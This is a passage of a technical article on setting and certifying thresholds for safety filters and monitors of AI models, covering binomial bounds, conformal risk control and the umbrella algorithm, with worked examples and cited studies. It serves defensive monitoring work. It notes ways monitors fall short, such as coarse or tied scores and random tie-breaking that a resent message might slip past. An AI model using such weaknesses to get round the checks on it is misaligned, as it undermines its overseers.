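| Wilson | 25 | 52 | 268 | 2,703 |
| Hoeffding | 150 | 600 | 14,979 | 1,497,867 |
| Normal approximation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hoeffding's bound is valid, but for a 1% target it requires fifty times as many labels as the exact bound. The difference is much smaller at high error rates. Langford compares the two on a classifier with 38 errors in 100 examples, allowing a 5% chance of failure on each side. The true error rate is between 26% and 50% by Hoeffding's inequality, and between 30% and 47% by the exact calculation.

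The relative-entropy form of the Chernoff bound is tighter, and it matches the exact bound when there are no errors. With three errors and a 5% target, it requires 186 examples, while the exact bound requires 153. There is little reason to use bounds like these for a plain count of errors, but they are useful for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as a severity score for each missed item, because the binomial distribution doesn't apply to those losses.

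### Planning the sample

The minimum numbers of examples determine when a result is good enough, but not how likely a filter is to achieve it. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) works out the case of a filter with a true false alarm rate of 0.5%, which meets a 1% target but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 harmless examples without an error. With the 60 harmful requests in the constructed example, a filter has a 55% chance of passing the 5% test if its true miss rate is 1%, and a 9% chance if it is 4%.

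To plan a sample, the operator guesses the true rate, perhaps from a small pilot on separate examples. For each possible n, they find the largest number of errors that would still certify the target, and then compute the chance that the filter makes no more errors than that. For a 5% target at 95% confidence, the results are:

| True miss rate | Smallest n with an 80% chance of passing | n from which the chance stays at 80% or more | Misses allowed at that n |
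|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 124 | 124 | 2 |
| 2% | 234 | 286 | 8 |
| 4% | 2,698 | 2,869 | 124 |

The two middle columns differ because the chance of passing rises and falls as n grows. With a true miss rate of 2% and 234 examples, the operator can allow six misses, and the filter passes 81% of the time. With 259 examples the limit is still six, but the filter has more opportunities to miss, so it passes only 74% of the time. At 260 the limit rises to seven, and the chance of passing rises again. A sensible choice of n is therefore one at which the limit has just gone up.

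The gap between the true rate and the target largely determines how many examples are needed. If the true rate is 4%, the operator has to distinguish 4% from 5%, and the random variation in the observed rate must be small compared with that one-point gap. This variation shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of examples. For a true rate p, an approximate formula is

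n ≈ [1.645 · √(α(1 − α)) + 0.842 · √(p(1 − p))]² / (α − p)²,

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of passing. It gives about 122, 252 and 2,740 for the three true rates in the table. The normal approximation is acceptable for this rough planning, as long as the operator uses the exact bound for the final certificate.

For small rates, the ratio of the true rate to the target is a convenient guide to the chance of passing. If the true miss rate is 1% and the target is 5%, 124 harmful examples give an 87% chance of passing. If the true false alarm rate is 0.2% and the target is 1%, the ratio is the same, and 628 harmless examples also give an 87% chance. An operator who collected both sets would have about a 76% chance of certifying both targets, with at least 90% confidence in the joint claim. This requires 752 labelled requests instead of 460, and a filter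 with both true error rates at a fifth of their targets at the same threshold.

Comparing two filters usually takes more data than certifying one. Kaur calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to bound a model's rate of harmful output at 1%. Having an 80% chance of showing a fall from 1% to 0.5% between two models takes about 3,679 prompts for each, by the same paper's calculation. An operator may therefore have enough data to certify a new filter but not enough to show that it is better than the old one.

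When a filter's true miss rate is close to the target, lowering the threshold may take less work than labelling thousands of harmful examples. Lowering it enough to bring the miss rate from 4% to 2% reduces the number of harmful examples needed from 2,869 to 286. The lower threshold causes more false alarms, and the operator has to choose it before scoring the examples that will certify it.

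## Conformal risk control: thresholds that are right on average

An operator with only one set of labelled examples usually wants to use it to choose the threshold. Conformal risk control allows this, unlike the bounds for a fixed threshold. The operator adds one imaginary error to the count at every threshold. This gives the average guarantee that the true error rate averages at most α over possible calibration sets.

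Conformal risk control grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Conformal prediction uses any model's scores to set a cut-off that a new example will cross with at most a chosen probability, whatever the distribution of the scores. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extended this from yes-or-no errors to losses of varying size.

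### The procedure

To limit false alarms, the operator:

1. scores the n harmless calibration requests and sorts the scores
2. counts the false alarms, k, at each possible threshold
3. keeps only the thresholds at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α
4. uses the lowest of these, which catches the most harmful requests.

To limit misses instead, the operator counts misses among the n harmful requests and uses the highest threshold that passes, which flags the fewest harmless requests.

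In the constructed example, with 400 harmless requests and a 1% target, the rule allows 3 false alarms, since 4/401 is just under 1%. A fourth would raise the bound to 5/401, or 1.25%. The lowest threshold with 3 false alarms is the fourth-highest harmless score, because the filter flags only scores above the threshold. With 60 harmful requests and a 5% target, the rule allows 2 misses, since 3/61 is 4.9% and 4/61 is 6.6%. The threshold for misses is just below the third-lowest harmful score.

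No single threshold meets both limits, because at 0.80 the filter makes one miss and one false alarm too many. An operator who prioritizes the false alarm limit would have to accept between 3 and 8 observed misses, depending on the exact scores.

Even so, the rule is far more lenient than the exact bound, which at 95% confidence allowed no errors of either kind. The average guarantee is weaker, but when Schirmer and colleagues monitored mathematical reasoning, thresholds with that guarantee caught more incorrect solutions than thresholds with the high-confidence guarantee.

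### Why the count needs one more error

Suppose we shuffle the next harmless request in with the 400 in the calibration set. If the 401 requests are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. If we could see all 401 scores, we could choose the lowest threshold that flags at most 4 of them. The new request would then be flagged with probability at most 4/401, just under 1%.

The operator sees only 400 of the scores, so they assume the worst and count the missing one as a false alarm, which leaves room for 3 others. Their threshold can't be lower than the one chosen from all 401 scores, so it can't be more likely to flag the new request. The argument doesn't require independence or any assumption about the scores.

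Angelopoulos and Bates state the same rule as a quantile. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th lowest harmless score, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 400 requests and a 1% target, that is the 397th lowest, or the fourth highest. Software packages define quantiles slightly differently, so sorting the scores and counting is safer than calling a quantile function.

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured how much the correction matters. Their filter checks the citations in AI-written answers and flags those whose source doesn't support the claim. They drew 1,000 random calibration sets of unsupported citations at each of four sizes, set thresholds with and without the correction, and counted how many of 200 other unsupported citations the filter caught:

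| Calibration examples | 90% target, uncorrected | 90% target, corrected | 95% target, uncorrected | 95% target, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84.8% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 96.0% |
| 50 | 88.1% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 89.2% | 90.1% | 94.2% | 95.1% |
| 200 | 89.6% | 90.1% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

The results agree closely with the theory. With 25 examples and a 90% target, the corrected rule uses the 24th of the sorted scores, which should catch 24 in 26, or 92.3%. The uncorrected result matches what the 22nd score should catch, 22 in 26, or 84.6%. Part of this shortfall comes from rounding 22.5, which is 90% of 25, down to 22. Rounding up to the 23rd score would have caught 88.5%, still below the target.

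With 200 calibration examples, the correction changes the catch rate by half a percentage point. That is negligible compared with a 10% limit on misses, but it would be half of a 1% limit on false alarms.

### The smallest usable calibration set

Even if the filter makes no errors (k = 0), (k + 1)/(n + 1) is 1/(n + 1), so n must be at least 1/α − 1. That is 19 examples for a 5% target, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Certifying a fixed threshold with 95% confidence takes about three times as many.

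With fewer examples, the operator should abstain, but software may return a threshold anyway. In the version that Angelopoulos and colleagues give, the procedure falls back on the most cautious setting if no threshold passes. The filter then flags nothing if the limit is on false alarms, or everything if the limit is on misses, so it is useless even though it satisfies the guarantee.

The minimum applies to each threshold separately. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a different threshold for each role that a field can play in an AI agent's tool calls. With five roles and a 5% target for each, this method needs at least 95 calibration fields, 19 per role.

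If no scores tie, the average error rate is exactly ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1), where the brackets mean rounding down. This is below α by less than 1/(n + 1), but the gap can be a large part of the target when the calibration set is small. With 99 harmless examples and a 1% target, the average is 1%. With 198, the rule still allows no false alarms, and the average drops to 0.5%, which makes the filter needlessly cautious about flagging requests. One more example allows one false alarm and brings the average back to 1%. The best sizes are one less than a multiple of 1/α. In the constructed example, 399 harmless and 59 harmful requests would have allowed the same numbers of errors as 400 and 60.

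In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) had a planner steer a simulated robot, a ball, through a maze while a filter refused actions likely to end in a collision. They had 598 hazardous actions for calibration and a 2% limit on misses, which allowed 10 misses. Here too, one more calibration example would have raised the number of allowed misses, in this case to 11.

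Three filters that encoded the camera image in different ways all let through about 2% of hazardous actions, as the guarantee requires, but two refused about 30% of safe actions and the third refused 16%. The guarantee holds even when the scores are useless. A filter that scored requests at random could keep its average miss rate to 5% by flagging 95% of all requests.

The guarantee also averages over different kinds of harm. One of the two worse filters had lost all information about a block that could appear anywhere in the maze. It met the 2% limit overall but let through 15% of the hazards that the block caused.

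### Losses of different sizes

Some misses do more harm than others. If L₁(t), …, Lₙ(t) are the losses on the calibration examples at threshold t, and no loss can exceed B, the general rule is to keep the thresholds at which

(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

We add B for the same reason we add 1, which is to assume the largest possible loss on the next item. If every error has a loss of 1, this is the same as the rule for counting errors.

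Suppose the operator in the constructed example assigns each missed request a loss of 1 if it is severe, 0.4 if it is moderate and 0.1 if it is minor, and limits the average loss to 0.05. With 60 harmful requests, the losses can total at most 0.05 × 61 − 1, or 2.05. If the 3 misses at a threshold of 0.80 are one severe request and two minor ones, the losses total 1.2 and the threshold passes, although it failed under the plain count. If the 8 misses at 0.90 are two severe, two moderate and four minor, the losses total 3.2 and the threshold fails.

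The operator has to set the severity weights before seeing which requests the filter misses. They also can't claim that the filter misses at most 5% of harmful requests, because the guarantee now covers the average loss per harmful request. Raising the maximum loss increases the number of harmful requests needed for calibration, which is at least B/α − 1, where B is the maximum loss and α is the limit on the average loss. If a severe miss had a loss of 10 and the limit stayed at 0.05, the operator would need at least 199 harmful requests instead of 19.

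A loss can also measure partial failure, such as the share of harmful messages a filter misses in one conversation. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested such a loss on images of gut polyps, where the model was allowed to miss an average of at most 10% of each polyp's pixels. With 1,000 calibration images, it missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

The choice of items to average over matters as much as the loss. *CORA* (2026) applies the rule to an AI agent that operates a phone. The loss is 1 when the agent carries out a harmful action, and it is averaged over all proposed actions, including the harmless ones. A 1% limit on this average is much weaker than a 1% limit on the miss rate. If 2% of proposed actions are harmful, a filter can miss half of them and still comply. If fewer than 1% are harmful, a filter complies even if it blocks nothing.

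The 1% limit is a share of all proposed actions, so harmful actions can make up more than 1% of those the agent carries out. If the filter blocks half of all proposals, they can make up 2%. An operator might prefer to limit the harmful share of the actions carried out, but the standard rule doesn't work for that.

### Measures that can move both ways

The argument for the added 1 assumes that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss on the new item. This holds for false alarms and misses, because each moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, but the share of flags that are wrong can move in both. Suppose the highest score belongs to a harmless request, the next three to harmful ones and the two after that to harmless ones. As the operator lowers the threshold past these six scores, the share of wrong flags falls from 100% to 50%, 33% and 25%, then climbs to 40% and 50%.

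*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) considers a classifier that can decline to answer, and rewrites its error rate on the cases it answers as an average loss. The share of a filter's flags that are wrong can be handled the same way, with a loss of 1 for a wrong flag, 0 for a correct flag and α for an unflagged request. The average loss is then at most α exactly when that share is at most α. Raising the threshold until a harmless request is no longer flagged lowers that request's loss from 1 to α, but doing the same for a harmful request increases its loss from 0 to α.

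With a loss like this, trying many thresholds can produce one that passes by luck. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses an extreme case in which the strictest threshold makes no errors, all the others have the same excessive error rate, and the observed rates are independent across thresholds. If the excessive rate is 20%, the target is 10% and there are 100 examples, each bad threshold has only a 0.23% chance of passing. With 1,000 bad thresholds, at least one passes about 90% of the time, and the chosen threshold's true error rate averages 18%. That average falls to 4% with 100 thresholds, and to 0.9% with 1,000 thresholds and 200 examples. Real filters are less prone to this, because neighbouring thresholds flag nearly the same items.

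One repair is to replace each item's loss with the worst loss it would have at the current threshold or any stricter one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee, but warn that it is useful only if the loss moves almost entirely in one direction. It is useless for wrong flags. Even a correctly flagged request would have a loss of α, because it would go unflagged at some stricter threshold. The average loss could then never fall below α, and with the added 1 no threshold would pass.

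Two recent papers instead lower the target to make up for the problem. Angelopoulos bases the reduction on how much the result changes when one example is left out. He estimated a reduction of 0.6 percentage points for an image classifier with 1,000 calibration examples, and of only 0.007 points for wrongly marked pixels in polyp images, with 500 examples. He made these estimates by resampling the calibration data, and has no proof that such estimates are always large enough.

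Aldirawi and colleagues give a reduction that depends only on the number of examples and the number of thresholds tried. It requires no estimate, but it has to cover the worst case. For 100 thresholds, the reduction is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.8 points with 10,000. By their formula, getting it below one point takes about 32,000 examples, so the method can't support a 1% target with fewer.

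For a safety filter, it is usually simpler to limit either the false alarm rate or the miss rate, measure the other, and calculate the share of wrong flags from the two rates and the proportion of live traffic that is harmful.

### Coarse and tied scores

The guarantee still holds when scores are tied, provided the operator counts every item that the filter would flag. But ties limit the choice of thresholds. If 30 harmless requests share a score, the filter flags either all of them or none, so the rule may have to use a threshold with an error rate far below the target.

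ConformalGuard, the email study by Bista and colleagues, shows how large this drawback can be. They gathered 39,935 emails from public collections and set aside 2,000 legitimate ones for calibration. With a 1% limit, the rule allows 19 false alarms among those 2,000. The test set held 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones. Across the whole collection, about 71% of the unwanted emails were ordinary spam and the rest were phishing. Their trained classifier was a version of BERT, a small language model. The table compares the conformal thresholds with thresholds set in the usual way on a separate validation set.

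| Scorer | Distinct scores | False alarms, validation threshold | Misses, validation threshold | False alarms, conformal threshold | Misses, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 11.3% | 0.1% | 43.6% |

Claude's fall from 4.0% to 0.8% probably comes from ties rather than the added 1, because the added 1 would reduce the number of false alarms allowed on the validation set only from 17 to 16. Counting the emails flagged at the validation threshold would have revealed the problem. For coarse scores, the conformal procedure helps mainly because it requires the operator to make this count.

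GPT-4o did so badly because of the gaps between its scores. The thresholds available near the target had false alarm rates of 0.1% and 1.5% on the test emails. With a limit of 1%, the rule had to choose the threshold with the 0.1% rate. Raising the limit to 5% reduced the misses to 11.3%. For Claude, the rule chose the same threshold at 5% as at 1%, so the misses did not change. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports similar plateaus for a model that states its own confidence, and a smoother curve for one whose confidence comes from a probe.

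Bista and colleagues tried two ways of filling the gaps. Asking GPT-4o three times with some randomness and averaging the answers gave 105 distinct scores. The filter then missed 26.8% of unwanted emails, with 0.5% false alarms. This method triples the number of model calls, and the operator has to settle on the averaging procedure before calibrating. The improvement seems to come from the averaging, since a single random answer per email gave 33 distinct scores but missed 71.5% of unwanted emails.

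The other way is to break ties at random, so that the filter flags only some of the emails that share the borderline score. This reduced GPT-4o's misses to 20.0%. False alarms averaged 1.1% on the test set, and chance could explain the difference from the 1% target. But 17% of the filter's decisions then depended on a random number, and two runs disagreed on 7% of the emails. This is awkward for an analyst who has to explain why the filter blocked one message and passed another with the same score. Attackers might also get a blocked message through by sending it again.

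In *Taming Variability*, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use randomness during calibration instead. They divide the examples into batches and randomly weight the losses within each batch, which makes the average loss smoother and the chosen threshold more stable. But a filter with 11 possible scores still has only about 11 useful thresholds. The method also replaces the added 1/(n + 1) with 1/(G + 1), where G is the number of batches. An operator who divided 1,000 examples into 50 batches would add 2.0% instead of 0.1%, so they could not use a 1% target.

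Both general-purpose models in ConformalGuard, GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, are old by the standards of late 2026, so their miss rates may be a poor guide to those of current models. Ties will remain a problem for any model that gives scores in round numbers, and an operator can check for them by counting the distinct scores near the threshold.

Bista and colleagues also varied the size of the calibration set, using only BERT and a 1% limit. The table gives the mean over repeated draws, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

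| Legitimate calibration emails | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 1.2% ± 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.6% ± 0.3 | 0.6% ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 0.5% ± 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.6% ± 0.0 | 0.5% ± 0.0 |

The average false alarm rate doesn't depend on the number of examples, but the spread does. With 100 emails, a threshold whose false alarm rate is one standard deviation above the mean would exceed the 1% limit. The zero spread at 2,000 is an artefact, because every draw of 2,000 from a pool of 2,000 is the same set. Draws of 1,000 from that pool also overlap heavily, so fresh sets of 1,000 emails would vary more than the table shows.

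Without ties, the rule should give an average close to 1.0% at all four sizes. The lower figure of 0.6% may come from ties among BERT's highest scores, or from chance, since every row uses the same pool and the same test emails. Another operator can't count on this safety margin. In one test on legitimate emails from a different source, BERT's false alarm rate was 2.1%.

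## Thresholds that hold with a stated confidence

The average guarantee applies across many calibration sets, but most teams draw one set, choose a threshold and use it for months. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the guarantee presumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use, which is impractical in a hospital.

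They tested a model that looks at an image of colon tissue and lists which of nine tissue types it might show. Conformal prediction controls which types go on the list, so that on average at least 90% of lists include the right one. They calibrated the model many times, with 10, 50 or 200 images, and checked each version on other images. The average was above 90% at every calibration size. But with 10 images, 19% of the calibrations produced lists that included the right type less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, almost none fell that low.

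### How the true rate varies

An operator can calculate this variation in advance. Suppose they set the threshold at the r-th highest of n harmless scores, which gives r − 1 false alarms on the calibration set.

For each calibration request, let U be the chance that a new harmless request will score higher. The operator can't observe U, but if there are no ties, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This is because a request has a U of 1% or less when its score is in the top 1% of harmless scores, which happens 1% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage.

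The threshold's true false alarm rate is the U of the request that set it. Higher scores have smaller values of U, so the rate is the r-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. It exceeds x only if at most r − 1 of those numbers are x or less. The chance of this is a binomial sum:

P(true rate > x) = Σ C(n, j) · x^j · (1 − x)^(n − j), for j from 0 to r − 1.

This distribution is Beta(r, n − r + 1). Its mean is m = r/(n + 1), which the conformal rule keeps at or below α. Its variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 2), so the standard deviation shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The miss rate has the same distribution when the operator sets the threshold just below the r-th lowest of n harmful scores.

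The law fits the colon images well. With 10 images and a 10% target, the conformal rule uses r = 1, and the chance of an error rate above 15% is 0.85^10, or 19.7%. The chance falls to 11% with 50 images and 1.5% with 200.

The quality of the filter doesn't enter into the law. It affects only how many harmful requests the filter catches.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves that ties can only make large error rates less likely than they are under the law. It also gives a simpler bound, in which the chance of exceeding the target by Δ or more is at most e^(−2nΔ²). The simpler bound is far too loose for small targets. With 400 harmless requests and a 1% target, the true rate exceeds 1.9% for about 5% of calibration sets, but the bound only limits that share to 93%.

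The Beta law requires independent examples. Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that it doesn't ensure that the calibration scores settle around their true distribution as n grows. If the requests come in related groups, their scores can be too high or too low together, and the true rate can vary much more than the Beta law predicts.

### How often the average threshold overshoots

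With 19 examples, the minimum for an average guarantee of 5%, the true rate still exceeds 5% for 0.95^19, or 38%, of calibration sets.

For the constructed example, the law gives these figures for each number of errors the operator might allow:

| Errors allowed | Average true miss rate (60 harmful) | Chance that it exceeds 5% | Average true false alarm rate (400 harmless) | Chance that it exceeds 1% |
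|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 19.2% | 0.50% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 41.7% | 0.75% | 23.7% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 64.7% | 1.00% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 82.0% | 1.25% | 62.9% |

The conformal rule allows 2 misses or 3 false alarms, so the true miss rate exceeds its target for about 42% of harmful calibration sets, and the true false alarm rate exceeds its target for about 43% of harmless ones. For one harmful set in 20, the true miss rate is above 10.1%, more than twice the target. For one harmless set in 20, the true false alarm rate is above 1.9%.

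Collecting more examples makes an overshoot smaller but no less likely. This table applies the conformal rule to a 1% limit on false alarms:

| Harmless examples | False alarms allowed | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% | Rate exceeded by one set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 399 | 3 | 43% | 1.9% |
| 999 | 9 | 46% | 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 49% | 1.2% |

The rule is designed to make the true rate match the 1% target on average across calibration sets. With few examples, the distribution of true rates is lopsided, because a rate can't fall below zero but can rise well above 1%. A few sets with very high rates balance a larger number with rates somewhat below 1%, so fewer than half exceed the target. As the number of examples grows, the distribution becomes narrow and nearly symmetrical, and about half the sets exceed the target.

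Rounding can reduce the chance of an overshoot for some values of n. With 198 harmless examples, the rule still allows no false alarms, and the chance is only 14%.

The spread also shows how large a set the operator needs for the true rate to land near the target. If d is the acceptable distance as a fraction of the target, the rate falls within that distance about 90% of the time when

n ≈ 2.7 · (1 − α) / (α · d²).

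| Target rate | Within half of the target | Within a fifth | Within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 610 | 2,400 |
| 5% | 210 | 1,300 | 5,100 |
| 1% | 1,100 | 6,700 | 27,000 |
| 0.1% | 11,000 | 68,000 | 270,000 |

Calibrating on 1,000 legitimate emails, the minimum Bista and colleagues recommend, therefore gives rather rough control of a 1% target. The true rate would usually be between 0.5% and 1.5%. For a 10% target, it would usually be between about 8.4% and 11.6%.

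### The umbrella algorithm

To get a high-confidence guarantee, the operator reduces the number of allowed errors until an overshoot is rare enough. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) describes this method as an "umbrella algorithm" that works with any classifier that produces a score. Neyman–Pearson classification, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, limits one kind of error and minimizes the other within that limit.

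For a limit on false alarms, the operator:

1. fixes α and δ and counts the n harmless calibration requests
2. calculates, for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the chance that the r-th highest score gives a true rate above α
3. takes the largest r for which this chance is at most δ, and sets the threshold at the r-th highest harmless score
4. abstains if the chance is above δ even for r = 1.

To limit misses, the threshold goes just below a chosen harmful score, found by counting up from the lowest. The smallest usable sample size, n, is the same as for a test with no errors.

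The algorithm allows exactly as many errors as the exact binomial bound does for a threshold fixed in advance. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) gives a short proof that this is valid even though the operator uses the same examples to find the threshold, and even when scores are tied.

Let q be the lowest threshold at which the true false alarm rate is at most α. Nobody knows q, but it doesn't depend on the calibration set. Any threshold at or above q meets the target, so the operator misses the target only if the r-th highest calibration score is below q. This happens only when fewer than r calibration requests score q or higher. Each request does so with probability at least α, so the chance that fewer than r do is at most the binomial sum in step 2.

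The search does not lower the stated confidence, because n, α and δ determine r before anyone sees the scores and raising the threshold never adds false alarms. An operator who ran the algorithm on several filters and kept the one with the fewest misses could no longer rely on that confidence.

In the constructed example, with δ = 5% for each error, the algorithm allows no misses in 60 and no false alarms in 400. The two limits lead to very different thresholds:

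- **Limit on false alarms:** the threshold is the highest harmless score, somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95. The filter misses between 8 and 15 of the 60 harmful requests.
- **Limit on misses:** the threshold is just below the lowest harmful score, somewhere between 0.50 and 0.70. The filter flags between 9 and 20 of the 400 harmless requests.

A single threshold could meet both limits only if every harmful request in the calibration set scored higher than every harmless one. Here the scores overlap, so the operator can't claim that one threshold meets both limits. They can still guarantee either limit alone with 95% confidence, or use a separate threshold for each limit and send requests that score between the two for review.

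### What the extra confidence costs

Tong and colleagues compared the umbrella algorithm with the common practice of choosing the lowest threshold whose observed error rate is within the target, which they set at 5% false alarms. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 scores each. About half the scores in each dataset came from a normal distribution with mean 0, which can stand for harmless requests, and the rest from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. About half of the thresholds chosen by the common practice had true rates above 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over five parts of the data, did no better, because it estimates the rate without adding a margin for chance. The umbrella algorithm kept at least 95% of its thresholds within the target.

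Thresholds that hold with a stated confidence miss more harmful requests. With exactly 5% false alarms, a filter with these scores would miss 36% of harmful requests. Given 500 harmless calibration scores, the umbrella algorithm allows 16 false alarms, which gives an average true false alarm rate of 3.4%. At that rate, the filter misses 43% of harmful requests.

A limit is harder to guarantee when the class it applies to is rare. Tong and colleagues also studied data for predicting state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations came before the start of one. Their method uses half of the rare cases to train the classifier, which leaves about 30 to set the threshold. Thirty cases can't support a limit on misses below 7.4% with 90% confidence. As an illustration, the team read a limit of 20% off a chart of the trade-off and suggested it was reasonable if political scientists could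 accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations. An operator who picked a target this way would need fresh examples to certify it, because choosing among many targets after seeing the results is another search.

Deng applied the same rule to cameras that check factory products for defects. Inspectors can treat it as a tolerance limit, an idea Deng traces to Samuel Wilks's work in 1941. With 150 defect-free images and 95% confidence, the rule allows false alarms on 8 of those images for a 10% target, 2 for a 5% target and none for a 2% target. It can't support a 1% target, since even a threshold at the highest of the 150 scores would give only 78% confidence.

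Deng then checked thresholds with a 10% target on 786 other images of defect-free magnetic tiles. Two detectors, each calibrated on three different splits of the data, gave six thresholds. Five had observed false alarm rates between 4.8% and 9.2%, but the sixth had 12.3%. The guarantee allows occasional failures, and by the Beta law about 3% of calibration sets should give a true rate above 10%. Only about one set in 300 should give a true rate as high as 12.3%. The sixth threshold's true rate may be lower than the observed 12.3%, although the 95% interval starts at 10.2%. Deng also could not establish whether the groups in the dataset came from separate production units, so the images may not be independent.

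Sometimes the rare class is too small for any rule of this kind. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a lung cancer dataset in which 31 of 181 patients had mesothelioma. To misdiagnose at most 5% of mesothelioma patients, with 95% confidence, the umbrella algorithm needs at least 59 of them just to set the threshold. They propose a method with no minimum sample size, which assumes that the measurements in both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. It calculates the threshold from estimates of the means and covariance.

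Assuming that scores follow a normal distribution is a poor substitute for collecting more harmful examples when the operator needs to certify a safety filter. The threshold depends on the tail of the distribution, where a small sample has few or no scores, so the operator can't use the data to check whether the assumption holds there. Filter scores also often bunch near 0 and 1, which makes the assumption doubtful. The resulting threshold might work well, but the operator's claim about the tail would rely on the assumption rather than the examples.

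### Correcting a small calibration set

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, use the Beta law to correct conformal prediction in engineering. Their models replace slow simulations, such as those of airflow over an aircraft, and give a range that should contain the right answer. With 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, the team found that about 46% of calibrations produced ranges that contained the right answer less than 90% of the time, and about 10% produced ranges that contained it less than 86% of the time.

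The correction keeps the conformal procedure but chooses a stricter rank, so that the 90% target holds with 95% confidence. This is the umbrella algorithm applied in another setting. With 100 calibration examples, the ordinary conformal rule allows 9 errors and the corrected rule allows 4. The stricter rank makes the ranges wider than a 90% target would otherwise require, and they contain the right answer about 95% of the time on average.

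Because errors come in whole numbers, accepting slightly lower confidence can sometimes make the method noticeably less strict. Here, allowing 5 errors would still give 94.2% confidence. An operator can make this choice before seeing the scores, since the calculation uses only n, α and δ.

The correction also addresses part of the objection from Kladny and colleagues, who write that guarantees for a single calibration set become useful only when the set is very large. They keep the ordinary conformal rank and examine how far the error rate might stray. With a stricter rank, 29 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, though the lists of tissue types might be too long to help a doctor. Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that their criticism does not generally apply to methods built for a high-confidence guarantee.

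An operator who has already deployed a threshold with an average guarantee can use the law in reverse, as Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest. They keep the filter and threshold unchanged and use the existing calibration examples to calculate the error rate they can claim with 95% confidence. In the constructed example, the operator can claim a false alarm rate of at most 1.9% for the conformal threshold set on false alarms, and a miss rate of at most 10.1% for the one set on misses.

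Small sets are common even in large projects, because engineers often want a separate guarantee for each part of an aircraft. Filter operators may likewise want one for each kind of harm. To limit misses to 5% for each of five kinds, with 95% confidence in each limit, an operator needs at least 59 harmful requests of each kind, or 295 in all. For 95% confidence that all five limits hold together, the operator could use δ = 1% (99% confidence) for each, which raises the minimum to 90 of each kind, or 450 in all.

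### When an average guarantee is enough

When Schirmer and colleagues monitored mathematical reasoning, average thresholds caught more wrong solutions than high-confidence ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral-7B worked through the problems step by step, and another model scored each step. The monitor raised an alarm as soon as a score suggested the solution was wrong. Over 10 runs, each kind of threshold kept false alarms within its guarantee. Average thresholds also caught wrong solutions slightly sooner, though both kinds typically raised the alarm about halfway through the solution.

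Part of the difference in solutions caught comes from using the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound to set the high-confidence thresholds. This bound is looser than the exact binomial for counts of errors. For a 5% target with 95% confidence, it requires 181 examples to allow three errors, while the exact binomial requires 153. An operator who counts false alarms or misses can use the exact binomial, and can therefore expect to give up somewhat less than this comparison suggests.

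The average guarantee is still a reasonable choice for a company that sets a separate threshold for each of 200 customers. If each threshold is set using 400 fresh harmless requests and the customers have similar amounts of traffic, their combined false alarm rate will almost certainly be between 0.9% and 1.1%. But about 43% of the customers will have a rate above 1%, so the company should not promise each customer a rate of 1% or less.

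The choice between the two rules matters less with a very large calibration set. For 9,999 harmless requests and a 1% target, the conformal rule allows 99 false alarms in the calibration set, and the umbrella algorithm, at 95% confidence, allows 83. The true false-alarm rates average 1.0% and 0.84%. If the operator could tolerate a rate of 1.2%, the conformal threshold would probably work just as well and catch a few more harmful requests.

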